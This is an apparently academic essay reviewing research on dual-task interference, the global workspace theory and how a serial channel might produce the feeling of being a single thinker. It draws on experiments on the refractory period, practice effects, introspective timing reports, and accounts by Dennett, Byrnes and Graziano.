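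In *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference*, Den Otter, Dame and colleagues (2026) go further and dispute that there is a fixed bottleneck. They argue that earlier studies could not show whether the order of processing varied, because they averaged over many trials. They reanalysed EEG recordings from 24 people who pressed a key to report the colour of a square and then judged the pitch of a tone. Using trials with a gap of 1,200 milliseconds, they trained a model to detect the start of three operations in each task, which they labelled encoding, central and response. They then applied the model to trials with a gap of 300 milliseconds and found six orders. Some people mostly started all of one task's operations before any of the other's, while others interleaved them.

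Three of the six orders fit the three-stage model because the second task's central operation begins only after the first task's response operation. In the other three it begins earlier, and in one of these it precedes the first task's central operation. Taken at face value, trials with these three orders break the rule that only one decision runs at a time.

This evidence is less decisive than it sounds. The model detects when operations start but not when they end, and the operation labelled "response" may include some of the selection that the three-stage model puts in the central stage. Den Otter and colleagues point out that their model nearly always found the correct, non-overlapping order when the stimuli were 1,200 milliseconds apart. But at that gap even quite large timing errors would leave the order unchanged, whereas at 300 milliseconds smaller errors could reverse it. The variation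 between people and between trials may well be real. It shows that an average can conceal several ways of getting through two tasks, but not how often two decisions run at the same time.

### Sharing instead of queuing

According to the capacity-sharing account, two central decisions can run at the same time but have to divide a limited resource. A person might give 70 per cent of it to the first task and 30 per cent to the second, as *Dual task interference on early perceptual processing* (Duncan, Roberge and colleagues, 2020) explains. The bottleneck is the special case in which the first task gets all of the resource until it is finished.

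In the earlier example, the two decisions could instead share the resource equally while they overlap. With the same 50-millisecond gap, the first decision begins at 100 milliseconds and has the whole resource until the second begins at 150. The first then has 200 milliseconds of work left, which takes 400 at half speed, so it ends at 550 instead of 350. The second then has 50 milliseconds of work left and, with the whole resource available, finishes at 600.

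| | First response time | Second response time |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | 450 ms | 650 ms |
| Equal sharing | 650 ms | 650 ms |

The second response takes exactly as long as it would in a queue, because the total amount of central work is the same. Researchers therefore have to look at the first task, since a delay in the second fits both accounts. In this example, sharing makes the first answer 200 milliseconds later without making the second any earlier, so someone who could share would have a good reason not to.

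In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the first response was only 32 milliseconds slower at the short gap than at the long one, far less than equal sharing would produce. Sigman and Dehaene found no such slowing when the order of the tasks was fixed. They did find slowing when the order was unpredictable, which could be a sign of sharing but also fits their own explanation that people need time to set up the task. Equal sharing looks unlikely in these experiments, but a small and variable share for the second task is harder to rule out.

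Perception may not be as free of interference as the three-stage model assumes, either. Duncan and colleagues asked people to classify a tone and then say which side of a briefly shown square had a gap in it. A mask replaced the square after less than 200 milliseconds, so anyone who was slow to take it in could not look again. People made more mistakes the sooner the square followed the tone. Over four experiments, the researchers ruled out shifts of spatial attention and switches between senses, tasks and hands as the cause.

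By the end of this series, the procedure resembled the one used for the attentional blink, in which people miss a second stimulus because they are still processing the first. Duncan and colleagues think the blink and the delay in queued decisions may have a common explanation. People can respond late to a second stimulus if it stays available, but it may be lost if a mask wipes it out. If they are right, the queue for decisions and the competition for conscious access could involve the same limit, as they must if the central stage is the workspace.

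### What practice changes

Yue and colleagues argue that people do not choose to queue decisions, citing experiments in which people kept doing tasks serially even though they would have earned more by doing them in parallel. The most prominent evidence against this view comes from research on practice. Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, gave a small group of students two easy tasks that began at the same moment. The students said "one", "two" or "three" to a low, medium or high tone, and pressed one of three keys according to the position of a circle. They were told to give both tasks equal priority, could respond in either order, and earned bonuses for speed.

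In the first session that combined the tasks, doing both at once slowed the spoken answers by 121 milliseconds and the key presses by 46, compared with blocks of a single task. By the fifth session, after about 2,000 trials of each task, these slowdowns had fallen to 11 and 4 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from zero. The delay returned when the researchers gave the same people instructions like those used in experiments on the refractory period, telling them to prioritize the tone task and always answer it first. Schumacher and colleagues concluded that people can make two decisions at once, and that the usual delay comes partly from cautious scheduling that the instructions encourage.

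A bottleneck could still exist and go undetected, because practice shortens the central stage and two short decisions may not overlap. Suppose the circle takes 100 milliseconds to perceive and, after practice, 50 to decide about, while the tone takes 150 to perceive. The first decision ends at 150 milliseconds, just as the second is ready to begin, so neither task has to wait even though only one decision can run at a time. *Learning to achieve perfect timesharing* (2005) models this possibility for a related experiment. In the model, practice cuts the serial stage to at most 50 milliseconds, and the expected delay from doing both tasks is often less than 10 milliseconds.

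Other results also support a hidden bottleneck. In a further experiment, Schumacher and colleagues made the decision take longer by pairing positions and fingers less naturally. After six sessions, doing both tasks at once barely slowed some people, but across the group it still slowed spoken answers by an average of 96 milliseconds and key presses by 56. *Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing* (2004) identifies confounds in the earlier demonstrations and reports significant interference in two experiments designed to minimise them. More recently, Schubert, Liepelt and Strobach had people practise for up to 12 days, responding to the size of a circle by hand and the pitch of a sound by voice. People became much faster, but their processing was still not fully parallel, and even small changes to the tasks made them slower and less accurate again, Carrier Management (2026)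 reports.

A third possibility is that practised tasks stop using the central stage. Sigman and Dehaene suggest that, after enough training, a stimulus may trigger its response directly, without an accumulation of evidence. Practice would then send fewer tasks through the bottleneck without widening it. The woman on her way to work can keep her footing while she thinks about fares because walking no longer needs a central decision.

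### Taking turns without a centre

All the explanations so far assume some central resource that people queue for, share or learn to avoid. Samuel Feng, Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and their colleagues have instead proposed that people do tasks one at a time because the tasks use the same representations. If two tasks need the same representation for different purposes, doing them one at a time prevents their contents from getting mixed up.

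Suppose the number and tone tasks both use one internal scale from low to high. The number is 21, which is low, and the tone is high. If both tasks are active, the scale has to represent "low" and "high" at the same time, and nothing on it indicates which value belongs to which hand. Suppressing the tone task until the number task is finished removes the ambiguity. The brain could avoid the problem by giving each task its own scale, but it would then have to learn the difference between low and high twice. Feng, Musslick and Cohen's group see a trade-off in which shared representations make new tasks quicker to learn but allow fewer tasks to run at once.

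*The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking* (Otermans, Parton and Szameitat, 2021) describes an argument that serial processing can be a good strategy even for a brain that is physically able to do two tasks at once. When two decisions overlap, the brain has to work out which response belongs to which stimulus, and handling one task at a time solves this automatically. On this view, the control processes that suppress one task and switch to the other produce the bottleneck. If the bottleneck is instead structural, the brain needs those processes to cope with it.

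Shared representations would produce serial behaviour without a single central reasoner, because the conflicts are local. Trains have to take turns on a single-track section of railway. A country could have hundreds of these sections, so that most pairs of trains had to wait for each other somewhere, even though no section carried every train. Similarly, the number and tone tasks might need the same scale of magnitude, and two conversations might need the same representations of words. Someone with a brain like this would do demanding things one at a time, and could have the impression of a single reasoner turning from one to the next. That impression would come from turn-taking in many places, with no one channel corresponding to the reasoner.

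The two views disagree about whether unfamiliar tasks that share no representations should have to queue. They should if there is a single central channel, but otherwise they should run together from the start. This is difficult to test because researchers can rarely tell in advance which representations two tasks use. One approach is to measure the overlap directly. *Working Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex* describes experiments in which Watanabe and Funahashi trained monkeys to do a memory task and an attention task together. Largely the same groups of prefrontal neurons took part in both tasks, and the more the groups overlapped, the more the tasks interfered with each other.

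The shared-representation proposal predicts this relation, but a central channel could also produce it. The monkeys' memory suffered more as the attention task became harder, and a harder task could both recruit more neurons and occupy a single channel for longer. A stronger test would vary the overlap while keeping task difficulty constant.

The variety of tasks that interfere with one another is hard to explain with a purely local account. Researchers have found the delay with hands, feet, voices and eyes, and with mental rotation and memory as well as simple choices. The sounds and eye movements that Yue and colleagues used have little obvious connection with colours and fingers, yet combining the tasks slowed people by half a second. If nearly all unfamiliar tasks share the representations in one frontal and parietal network, then that network is close to being a single bottleneck that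 every task has to pass through. Yue and colleagues take this middle position, linking the bottleneck to a general-purpose system whose flexibility limits it to one task at a time. A simulated router made of spiking neurons produces a similar queue.

Even so, a network that many tasks share doesn't necessarily reason. The refractory period experiments can't show whether this one does, because participants already had the rule for every task and didn't have to find a plan.

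### One decision, several items

A workspace that holds one content seems to conflict with estimates of working memory, the store for information that people are currently using. A common estimate, associated with the psychologist Nelson Cowan, is that working memory holds three or four items when people cannot rehearse or group them. Many people can repeat back a longer list of letters because they can say the letters over to themselves or join them into familiar groups.

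The refractory period shows how many decisions can run at once, while memory tests show how many items people can keep available. A single decision may use several items. For example, to judge which of two fares is cheaper, the woman needs both prices but makes only one comparison.

Items could also stay available without constantly occupying the channel. Otermans and colleagues use a model by Barrouillet and Camos in which attention goes entirely to one thing at a time, and memories fade unless attention returns to refresh them. Suppose, for illustration, that a memory lasts two seconds without attention and takes half a second to refresh. Refreshing each item in turn can then maintain four items. If another task takes up a quarter of the time, only one and a half seconds out of every two are left for refreshing, and the limit falls to three. A strictly serial process can therefore maintain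 several items, but fewer when it is busy with other tasks.

Otermans and colleagues gave people five, six or seven letters to remember and filled the interval before recall with either single tasks or pairs of overlapping tasks. People recalled fewer letters in the correct order after the overlapping tasks. Coordinating two tasks therefore seems to draw on the same attention that keeps the letters in memory. Responding to another task also interferes with getting items into memory. In *Visual-manual response selection produces dual-task interference in auditory-verbal memory encoding*, Hensen, Koch and Hirsch (2026) played people items to remember while they were responding to visual stimuli. People recalled an item less well if it came 300 milliseconds after the visual stimulus, when they were probably still choosing a response, than if it came 700 milliseconds after.

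These results show that memory and decisions compete, but not where the remembered items are stored. Specialists may store them outside the workspace, which then takes them up one at a time, or the workspace may hold a single content that combines three or four items, such as a train time, a fare and a destination. This matters for access unity because, if the workspace takes up one item at a time, the woman can consult the fare and then the train time, but has to combine them before the first one fades. If it holds a combined content, she has access to both at once, and only a further question, such as whether her sister will be at home, has to wait.

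## How a shared broadcast could produce a feeling of unity

Whether the workspace carries one item or a small combination of items, all the specialists it reaches receive the same content. That shared content could be what makes a mind of many parts seem like one thinker. The argument has five steps:

1. Competition selects one content at a time for the workspace.
2. Every specialist that can use this content receives it.
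3. Memory, speech and action therefore work from the same content, so they agree with one another.
4. When people report on their own thinking, their reports draw on that content too.
5. The system therefore describes itself as one thinker, dealing with one thing at a time.

Suppose the woman walking to work is thinking about train fares when her sister phones and asks what is on her mind. She says "fares", then opens a ticket app, and that evening she remembers worrying about the cost. Everything she said, did and remembered is consistent with there being a single thinker. Other processes were dealing with the pavement and the shop signs at the time, but they contributed nothing to her answer.

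Made-up numbers can illustrate how much the broadcast contributes. If four contents are active in a person's brain, and speech, action and memory each take up one at random, all three would match only one time in 16, compared with every time under a perfect broadcast. If each system receives the broadcast nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random, all three would match about 79 per cent of the time. Even this fairly reliable broadcast would leave a mismatch about one time in five, and people would have to overlook most of these mismatches to keep feeling like one thinker.

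Steps 1 to 3 explain why people rarely catch themselves saying one thing while doing another. Step 4 explains why they don't notice the rest of the processing. Step 5 goes further, from people not noticing any division to their having a positive impression of one thinker.

### One interpretation at a time

Agreement between specialists would contribute little to a feeling of unity if the broadcast contradicted itself. In *Global workspace dynamics*, Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013) claim that conscious contents are internally consistent at any moment, because incompatible broadcasts tend to degrade each other.

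Their examples include the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that doesn't show which of two square faces is in front. People see one face in front and then, after a while, the other, but not both at once. The corner of a room can flip in the same way when seen through a tube that hides the surroundings. If both interpretations of the cube were broadcast at once, a system preparing the hand to touch the nearer face would receive incompatible targets, and the language system would receive incompatible descriptions.

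In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017) explain the selection in terms of probability. Unconscious processes can represent several interpretations at once, each with its own probability, but only one sample from this distribution becomes conscious at a time. If the visual system gave one reading of the cube a probability of 60 per cent, a viewer would still see the cube entirely one way round, and perhaps later the other. Dehaene and his co-authors link this restriction to the need to act. A thirsty elephant can walk straight to the nearest water hole from as far as 50 kilometres away, which requires it to pool what it perceives and remembers, choose one destination and stick to it.

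Ambiguous figures are still weak evidence for a *global* workspace. Both readings of the cube are visual, so inhibition within the visual system could determine which one is seen without any broadcast. The rule that conscious contents must be consistent may also have exceptions. After staring at a waterfall, people who look at the rocks beside it report that the rocks seem to drift and yet stay where they are. The philosopher Tim Crane has argued that this experience has contradictory content.

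Consistency doesn't explain why compatible contents compete, either. A train fare and the strokes of a church clock don't contradict each other, but according to the theory they cannot both occupy the workspace at once. Baars and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity and admit that nobody has yet given a satisfactory reason for the limit. They suggest that it may be a biological trade-off for making contents so widely available.

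When the Necker cube flips, the new content contradicts the old one, but the viewer still feels like the same observer. This impression of a single observer outlasts each content, so it cannot come only from consistency among contents at a given moment.

### When speech and action disagree

Some experiments count against step 3. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, cite the finding that a visual illusion can change what people report without necessarily changing how they move. For example, a disc looks larger when small discs surround it than when large ones do, but people who reach for it may open their fingers to fit its real size.

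A defender of the argument can limit step 3 to deliberate action, and independent evidence supports that limit. Shea and Frith (2019), in *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition*, point to two kinds of patient. People with visual form agnosia, who have trouble recognising shapes, can reach for an object in front of them but do badly if it disappears and they have to reach for it from memory. People with optic ataxia reach poorly for objects in view but improve after a delay. Immediate reaching therefore seems to rely on a specialist system with its own visual information, while delayed reaching relies on working memory, which Shea and Frith identify with the workspace.

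If the specialist's estimate of the disc never enters the workspace, the person cannot notice that her fingers and her words don't match. The same may be true of skilled typists. Dehaene and colleagues report that they slow down after a mistake even when they don't consciously notice it. Some process has detected the error, but its result does not reach the typist's account of what she is doing. Cases like these weaken step 3 but support step 4, because they show how a divided system could keep describing itself as undivided.

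### Unified contents and the idea of a unified thinker

William James wrote in 1890 that a succession of feelings is not in itself a feeling of succession. The same reasoning applies to step 5. Thoughts that come one at a time, each consistent and widely available, do not by themselves amount to a thought about one thinker. A system can broadcast the same content to all its parts without representing itself as a single system.

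James also imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence. However hard each man thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. A global workspace solves this by giving all twelve the whole sentence. But it is still unclear why twelve men who each know the sentence should think of themselves as one.

*Unity of consciousness and other mental unities* says that the unity that interested Immanuel Kant includes people's awareness of themselves as the single common subject of many mental states. Kant warned against inferring from this awareness that one simple thing does the thinking. He imagined a series of substances, each passing its states and its consciousness of them to the next, as one elastic ball passes its motion to another. The last substance would be conscious of all the earlier states as its own, even though no single substance had been in all of them. So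 the idea of a single subject is additional to the states themselves, and a system with no single subject could have it.

Suppose the woman's workspace does carry the content "I am one thinker". Susan Hurley, who developed Kantian arguments about the unity of consciousness in *Unity and Objectivity*, is known for objecting that this would be just more content. Two separate streams of consciousness in one head could each include that thought, so it cannot be what unifies a mind.

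Hurley's objection is serious for any account of how experiences become phenomenally unified. It matters less here because felt cognitive unity is only an *impression* of unity, which even a false content can supply. James's objection is harder to avoid. If the impression is a content, the theory has to explain why the brain produces it, and broadcasting thoughts about fares and clocks does not explain that.

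### Adding self-monitoring

One reply is that the brain broadcasts information about itself as well as about the world. Dehaene and colleagues argue that such self-monitoring and global availability can each occur without the other. Self-monitoring appears early in life. In one experiment, infants about 18 months old pointed to one of two boxes to get a hidden toy, and waited longer for it when they had chosen correctly. In another, infants could ask their parents for help, and did so mainly when they were likely to be wrong.

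People also monitor what they are able to do. Children doing mental arithmetic know which procedures they can use, how fast each one is and how often it goes wrong, and they use this knowledge to choose a method. Similar knowledge about many kinds of problem could explain one part of felt cognitive unity, the sense that one could turn to something else. It would not explain why all the abilities seem to belong to the same reasoner, since a company can keep a full record of its employees' skills without taking the employees for one person.

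Shea and Frith tie monitoring more closely to the workspace. They argue that every content in the workspace carries a confidence rating, because contents from very different systems can only be weighed against each other on a common scale. In their example, someone considers buying a chocolate bar for a nephew who is allergic to nuts. She is unsure whether the bar is nut-free but very sure that she would regret making him ill, so she doesn't buy it. The ratings allowed her to combine perception, memory and emotion in making the decision.

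Shea and Frith disagree with Dehaene and colleagues about whether a content can be in the workspace without a rating of its reliability. Dehaene and colleagues cite false memories, which come to mind without an accurate sense of how reliable they are. Shea and Frith reply that an inaccurate rating is still a rating. They also cite evidence that people judge their own accuracy less well while manipulating items for an unrelated task, but not while only remembering them. We would expect this if the ratings and the manipulation both used the workspace, but Shea and Frith acknowledge that the result is not very specific, because a demanding second task impairs so many abilities.

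Even if they are right, a confidence rating isn't a model of a thinker. Being 80 per cent sure that the ticket office opens at nine is a measure of how reliable one representation is, not of whose it is. Shea and Frith stress that a rating need not represent the content a second time. Higher-order theories of consciousness do require a second representation, which represents one as being in a certain mental state. A thought such as "I am thinking about fares" at least mentions a thinker. *Learning to be conscious* (2019) gives reasons to think that higher-order theories can be reconciled with workspace theory.

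An artificial system may show what is missing when a workspace has no self-monitoring. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic identified a set of internal representations that a language model is poised to put into words. This set, which they called the J-space, resembles a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache were struck by the finding that it already existed in the base model, which had learned only to predict text. The base model's workspace did not seem to include self-monitoring, and later training added the perspective of an assistant. If the finding is right, broadcast can exist without a self-description, and step 5 does not follow from the first four steps alone. However, a language model differs from a brain in many ways, and a brain might never develop broadcast without a self-description.

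### Adding a model of attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano argues that the brain builds something closer to a model of a thinker, an *attention schema*, which is a simplified model of its own attention. He compares it to the body schema, the simplified model of the body that the brain uses to control movement. Someone holding an apple can describe the position of her arm but not how many muscles it contains, because the body schema leaves such details out. Graziano argues that the brain also models its attention because having a model of something makes it easier to control.

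In this theory, attention is a physical process in which some signals gain strength at the expense of others. The schema omits the neurons and the competition, so when people consult it, they find only that they have a kind of nonphysical mental hold on the apple that lets them know about it and react to it. If the woman's attention moves from fares to the clock, her model represents the same self taking hold of something new. This would explain why people still have the impression of being one observer when the Necker cube flips.

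The proposal adds the premise, between steps 4 and 5, that the brain represents its own selection of contents as the act of a single agent. Some evidence supports the schema's role in control. People can direct attention to a stimulus they are not aware of, but their attention is then less stable and adapts less well with training, as if the brain were controlling attention without the schema.

Graziano's account explains less about why there is one agent. The claim "I am aware of the apple" combines models of the self, the apple and the attention that links them. The attention schema explains the link, but the single self comes from the self-model. Being aware of an apple is also different from reasoning about it. The theory therefore explains the sense of being one observer better than the sense of being one reasoner who could work on any problem.

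Dehaene and Naccache now connect their theory to Graziano's. They argue that a system must maintain a model of its own capacities to route information flexibly, and they take seriously the possibility that human consciousness is a "user illusion", a fallible inner model of ourselves. In this combined account, the model describes what the workspace supplies and creates the impression of a self.

### Seeing more than the workspace holds

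Ned Block's overflow argument challenges step 1. Dehaene and colleagues hold that people can consciously access only one item at a time, and Baars and colleagues put the limit at one to four unrelated items. Experience seems to include far more, as when the woman sees a whole street while she thinks about fares.

Block, a philosopher, argues that people experience more than they can access at once. He relies on Sperling's experiment with flashed letters, in which people said they had seen all the letters and could report whichever row a tone picked out, but not the whole display. Since only about four letters could get into working memory, Block concludes that people experienced specific letters that never reached it.

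Workspace theorists accept that the brain held the details but deny that people experienced all of them. Before the tone, the workspace could have held a summary, such as "three rows of letters", and a few of the letters. The tone then directed attention to one row while its trace remained in the visual system, and those letters entered the workspace. People were right that they saw an array of letters, but they may have been wrong to think they saw the shape of each one, much as someone might think a fridge light is always on because it is on whenever they check.

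Summaries of this kind fit other parts of the theory, such as Shea and Frith's description of the contents of the workspace as highly compressed versions of what the specialists represent. The reply also helps explain people's testimony. Someone who says "I saw more than I can tell you" is reporting the surplus, so some information about it must have been available for reporting, and a summary would be enough to provide that.

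Repeating Sperling's experiment cannot settle the disagreement, which is about what the letters in the other rows were like before the tone. People can describe a letter only after gaining access to it, so Block can say that access came too late to reveal the experience, while his opponents can say that access created it.

If Block is right, the workspace cannot explain phenomenal unity, because many unified experiences would lie outside it. It could still explain felt cognitive unity. The woman cannot compare two fares, or two letters, until she has access to them, so even if she experienced more than she could access, she could reason with only a few items at once. We would then expect her to have the impression of a broad scene and, within it, one reasoner who deals with a small part at a time.

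### Dennett's serial machine

The argument assumes that there is a single stream of contents for people to describe, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett denies. In *Précis of Consciousness Explained* (1993), he attacks what he calls the Cartesian Theater, the idea of a central place in the brain where everything comes together and becomes conscious. He replaces it with many specialist circuits that work in parallel and produce "multiple drafts" of what is going on. Most drafts have a brief influence and vanish, while some take on further roles in quick succession.

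Dennett attributes the succession to a *virtual machine*, which in computing is a program that makes one kind of machine behave like another, as when a laptop runs games written for an old console. He thinks a parallel brain can similarly act like a serial computer without containing a serial part, because one coalition of specialists succeeds another. Some of this organisation is innate, but habits of thought, culture and above all language add to the innate part and can sometimes outweigh it. Closer to Truth's *Dennett's Multiple Drafts Model* adds that the self, for Dennett, is a "center of narrative gravity". An object's centre of gravity is a useful point for calculations, though no part of the object has to be there.

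Dennett's view is closer to workspace theory than this may suggest. Baars's specialists also form coalitions, the workspace has no fixed location, and Dehaene and Naccache equate broadcast with what Dennett calls "fame in the brain". They still disagree about the source of step 1. Workspace theorists believe the channel evolved to share information between specialists, whereas Dennett thinks people acquire much of the seriality. He also rejects the assumption behind step 4 that there is always an exact fact about which content was conscious at a given instant. This bears on how far anyone can trust people's reports of when their thoughts occurred.

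### Byrnes's learned self

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that the brain thinks one thought at a time but doubts that this explains the sense of a thinker. In his account, the brain uses predictive learning to model whatever it observes, including its own activity. It finds that any thought can occupy the cortex but that two cannot fully occupy it at once. It models this fact as "awareness", a sort of container that can hold any thought, one at a time. Byrnes regards this model as roughly accurate.

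The thinker comes from a different source. In *Intuitive self-models 3*, Byrnes explains it by comparing a rock with a live mouse. A person who handles a rock for a while can predict everything it does, but a mouse keeps surprising them, and the brain comes to treat the surprise as a property of the mouse, a kind of inner liveliness. If the mouse's unpredictable movements regularly end at the cheese, the brain also models it as wanting cheese.

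A toddler who has learned these concepts from people and animals then applies them to her own mind. When an idea appeals to her, a plan for achieving it comes to mind, and she could have predicted where the plan would lead but not the plan itself. She explains this with an entity inside her that wants things and decides how to get them, which Byrnes calls the Active Self. He argues that it corresponds to nothing real, since plans come from ordinary brain processes with their own causes.

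Byrnes's account separates two parts of felt cognitive unity. The sense of having one thing in mind at a time has a correlate in the mind's architecture, and the workspace is a good candidate for it. The sense that there is a reasoner is a learned interpretation that could have turned out differently. Byrnes concludes that nothing corresponds to this reasoner, but his conclusion depends on defining it as an uncaused source of decisions. Someone who meant only "whatever process makes my plans" might be referring to something real.

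The evidence that people experience the self differently is suggestive but uneven. Byrnes cites meditators who report that the Active Self has vanished while awareness remains, and people with dissociative identity disorder, who have more than one Active Self. He also argues that cultures locate the self in different parts of the body. The Roman poet Lucretius placed the mind in the middle of the chest, and the Japanese idea of *hara* seems to place it in the belly. But Byrnes began these cultural comparisons with a 1979 book on theatrical improvisation, and he could find no trace of one of the peoples it mentions.

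### Predictions that would separate the accounts

The accounts imply different results in at least three situations. The predictions in the table follow from the accounts, though not all proponents have stated them in this form.

| Situation | Broadcast alone produces the feeling | Dennett: people acquire much of their seriality | Byrnes: people learn the concept of a reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
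| Infants and animals without language | Serial access, and some feeling of unity | Much less serial thought | Serial access, with a different self-concept or none |
| A person stops feeling that there is a self who thinks | Selection or broadcast has changed | The habits behind the stream, or the story told about it, have changed | Selection and broadcast can be the same as before |
| Skilled planning without self-reflection | Feels like one reasoner at work | Depends on which drafts get promoted | No sense of a reasoner at the time |

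The first row counts against a strong version of Dennett's view. Dehaene and colleagues report that monkeys, like humans, show the attentional blink and central capacity limits, so neither language nor human culture is necessary for a bottleneck. Dennett can answer that he allows for innate design, and that making a monkey wait between two tasks is very different from producing a train of thought. Researchers would have to compare how people with different languages or training connect their thoughts to test his view properly, while checking that their basic bottleneck is the same.

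Studying meditators could test the second row. Researchers could measure the psychological refractory period in people before and after they report losing the sense of a self who thinks. If the feeling disappeared while the delay stayed the same, a serial channel would not be enough to produce the feeling, which would support Byrnes's account. If both changed, the workspace would look more important, although meditation might have affected attention and the feeling separately. Researchers could also ask the same people about awareness. Graziano thinks the brain builds its model of attention automatically, as part of its evolved design, whereas Byrnes thinks the brain learns the concept of awareness much as it learns any other. Graziano should therefore expect awareness to vary less across people and cultures than Byrnes should.

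Another test would interfere with self-monitoring alone. Inactivating prefrontal cortex can impair people's or animals' judgements of their own performance while leaving the performance intact. If self-monitoring helps to produce felt cognitive unity, a milder, temporary disruption of prefrontal cortex in human volunteers should weaken their sense of being a single reasoner, even though doing one task would still delay another.

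The third row is the hardest to test. Byrnes gives the example of somebody trying to quit smoking who spots a cigarette at the bottom of his father's bag, takes everything out, removes the cigarette and puts everything back. The plan has several steps in the right order, but he might say that he did it "unthinkingly". Byrnes suggests that the thought of *himself* getting the cigarette never came up. If such planning uses the workspace but involves no sense of a reasoner, broadcast is not sufficient for the feeling. But asking the man during the act would make him reflect on himself, which might create the sense of a reasoner. If researchers ask him later, he may assume that he decided to do it and falsely remember a reasoner.

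## Timing reports and split brains as tests of felt unity

If felt cognitive unity reflects a shared broadcast, interfering with the broadcast should change how people experience their own thinking. Two lines of research come close to testing this, although neither measured the feeling directly. Some psychologists have made two tasks compete for the central decision stage and asked people what they noticed. Others have studied patients whose surgeons cut the main connection between the halves of the brain, to learn whether the operation left one thinker or two.

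### A delay that people miss

People often seem not to notice the refractory period, even when it delays their second response by half a second. In *Limits on introspection*, Corallo, Sackur and colleagues (2008) asked 13 people to estimate their response time after every trial. When the only task was to compare numbers, the estimates followed the actual times closely. In the double task, people judged a tone and then compared numbers. The sooner the number followed the tone, the longer people took to respond to it, but their estimates did not reflect this delay.

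In *Mapping introspection's blind spot* (2010), Marti, Sackur and colleagues looked for the missing time by giving ten people a sound and a visual target, zero to one second apart. Dehaene (2011) explains in *Introspection et métacognition*, a lecture on these experiments, that the participants first practised judging how long sounds lasted, until their estimates correlated with the true durations at about 0.90. After each trial of the double task, they estimated their two response times, the gap between the sound and the target, and how long before or after their decision about the sound the target had appeared.

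Their estimates for the sound were good, but their estimates for the target again left out the delay in answering it. When the sound and the target appeared together, people judged that the target had come about 250 milliseconds later. When the gap between the two was 232 milliseconds or less, they judged that the target had appeared at about the moment they decided about the sound, although it must have been on the screen well before that.

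Marti and colleagues explained all this with a single hypothesis, that people cannot become aware of the target while they are deciding about the sound and so start timing their response late. Workspace theory predicts this if deciding about one thing and becoming conscious of another require the same channel.

The earlier three-stage example shows how the wait would disappear from a person's estimate of their response time. With a gap of 50 milliseconds, the second response took 650 milliseconds, and the first 300 passed before the first decision ended. Someone who became aware of the second target only when that decision ended would estimate a response time of 350 milliseconds.

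| Gap | True response time to the target | Estimate if awareness has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 650 ms | 350 ms |
| 300 ms | 450 ms | 400 ms |
| 1,000 ms | 450 ms | 450 ms |

The estimates in the table rise slightly as the gap gets longer, because at long gaps people are also aware of the target while they are still perceiving it. Bryce and Bratzke (2014), in *Introspective reports of reaction times in dual-tasks reflect experienced difficulty*, predicted this rise from simulations and pointed out that neither of the original experiments had found it. The experiments had 13 and 10 participants, so the researchers could have missed a small rise. Corallo did find that making the number harder to perceive lengthened people's estimates only at long gaps, which fits the hypothesis.

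A later study, *Subjective estimates of total processing time in dual-tasking* (Bratzke and Bryce, 2022), did find a rise, but probably for a different reason. It tested 16 people, whose second responses were 255 milliseconds slower at the shortest gap than at the longest. But their estimates rose from 561 milliseconds at the shortest gap to 683 at the longest. Nearly all of this rise came from people who had spent the first half of the session estimating how long whole trials lasted. Trials with longer gaps last longer, and these people seem to have carried that knowledge over into their estimates of single responses.

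### What the estimates measure

The 250-millisecond gap that people reported between simultaneous stimuli may not reflect late awareness, because Corallo's group had found a similar error in people who only watched the stimuli and had no tasks to do. *Distorted subjective reports of stimulus onsets under dual-task conditions* (Bratzke, Bryce and Seifried-Dübon, 2014) suggests that people were avoiding the ends of the rating scale. Marti's scale ran from 0 to 1,000 milliseconds, so anyone reluctant to click on the end would overestimate a gap of zero.

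Bratzke and colleagues had twenty people do two tasks while a dot circled a clock face every 2.4 seconds, then show where the dot had been when each stimulus appeared. Their second responses were up to 451 milliseconds late. If only the second stimulus has to wait for awareness, people should place the first one equally well whatever the gap between the two stimuli, but their reports of it shifted as the gap grew. People seem to judge when stimuli appeared partly by when they responded.

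They may also judge their response times by how hard a task felt, and waiting does not make a task harder. A traveller who queues for ten minutes and then spends one minute at the counter might say that buying the ticket took a minute, even though she was aware of the queue. Bryce and Bratzke favour this explanation, and it fits two cases in which people do notice how multitasking affects their response times. According to *Timing of internal processes*, people's estimates include the extra time needed to switch between tasks that don't overlap. Bratzke and Janczyk (2020), in *Introspection about backward crosstalk in dual-task performance*, found that estimates also reflect crosstalk, in which the response required by one task helps or hinders the response to the other. Switching and conflict plausibly feel like effort, whereas waiting for a decision stage to become free may not feel like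 anything.

Another possibility is that the trials are hard to time. In *Are participants' reports of their own reaction times reliable?*, Bryce and Bratzke (2017) replayed one group's trials to new people, with a vibration in each hand in place of the key presses. These observers had no tasks to do, yet on the usual rating scale they also failed to report a delay of 360 milliseconds, so the failure was at least partly due to the scale. When people instead placed all four events on a timeline, observers could reproduce the delay, but those who had done the tasks still could not. Doing the tasks therefore interferes with people's knowledge of their timing, but not necessarily because they became aware of the second stimulus late.

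### Tone first or picture first

Nearly all these experiments presented a sound followed by something to look at. In 2022 Bryce and Bratzke reported six experiments, each with 16 people, that used the timeline and varied the order. In the three that began with a tone, people missed the delay. In the three that began with a symbol or number and ended with a tone, people correctly reported that a short gap had slowed their second response more than their first.

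As Bratzke and Bryce argue, this is hard to reconcile with a bottleneck in consciousness that applies to every kind of content. Such a bottleneck should delay awareness of a tone just as it delays awareness of a picture. Another of the six experiments tested the hypothesis more directly by making the decision about the tone harder. If awareness of the symbol has to wait for that decision, people should have placed the symbol later on the timeline, but they did not.

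Bryce and Bratzke think the difference lies in memory. The response buttons clicked, so when the picture came first, the tone and two clicks followed it. People could store these three sounds as a short rhythm and replay it when they filled in the timeline. When the tone came first, the picture interrupted the sounds, and people had to remember a mixed sequence while still busy with the tasks. In those trials they did better with more time between the two middle events, which would have given them a chance to refresh their memories. The explanation also leads to predictions that don't follow from a bottleneck in consciousness, such as that muffling the clicks with noise-cancelling headphones should make people less accurate.

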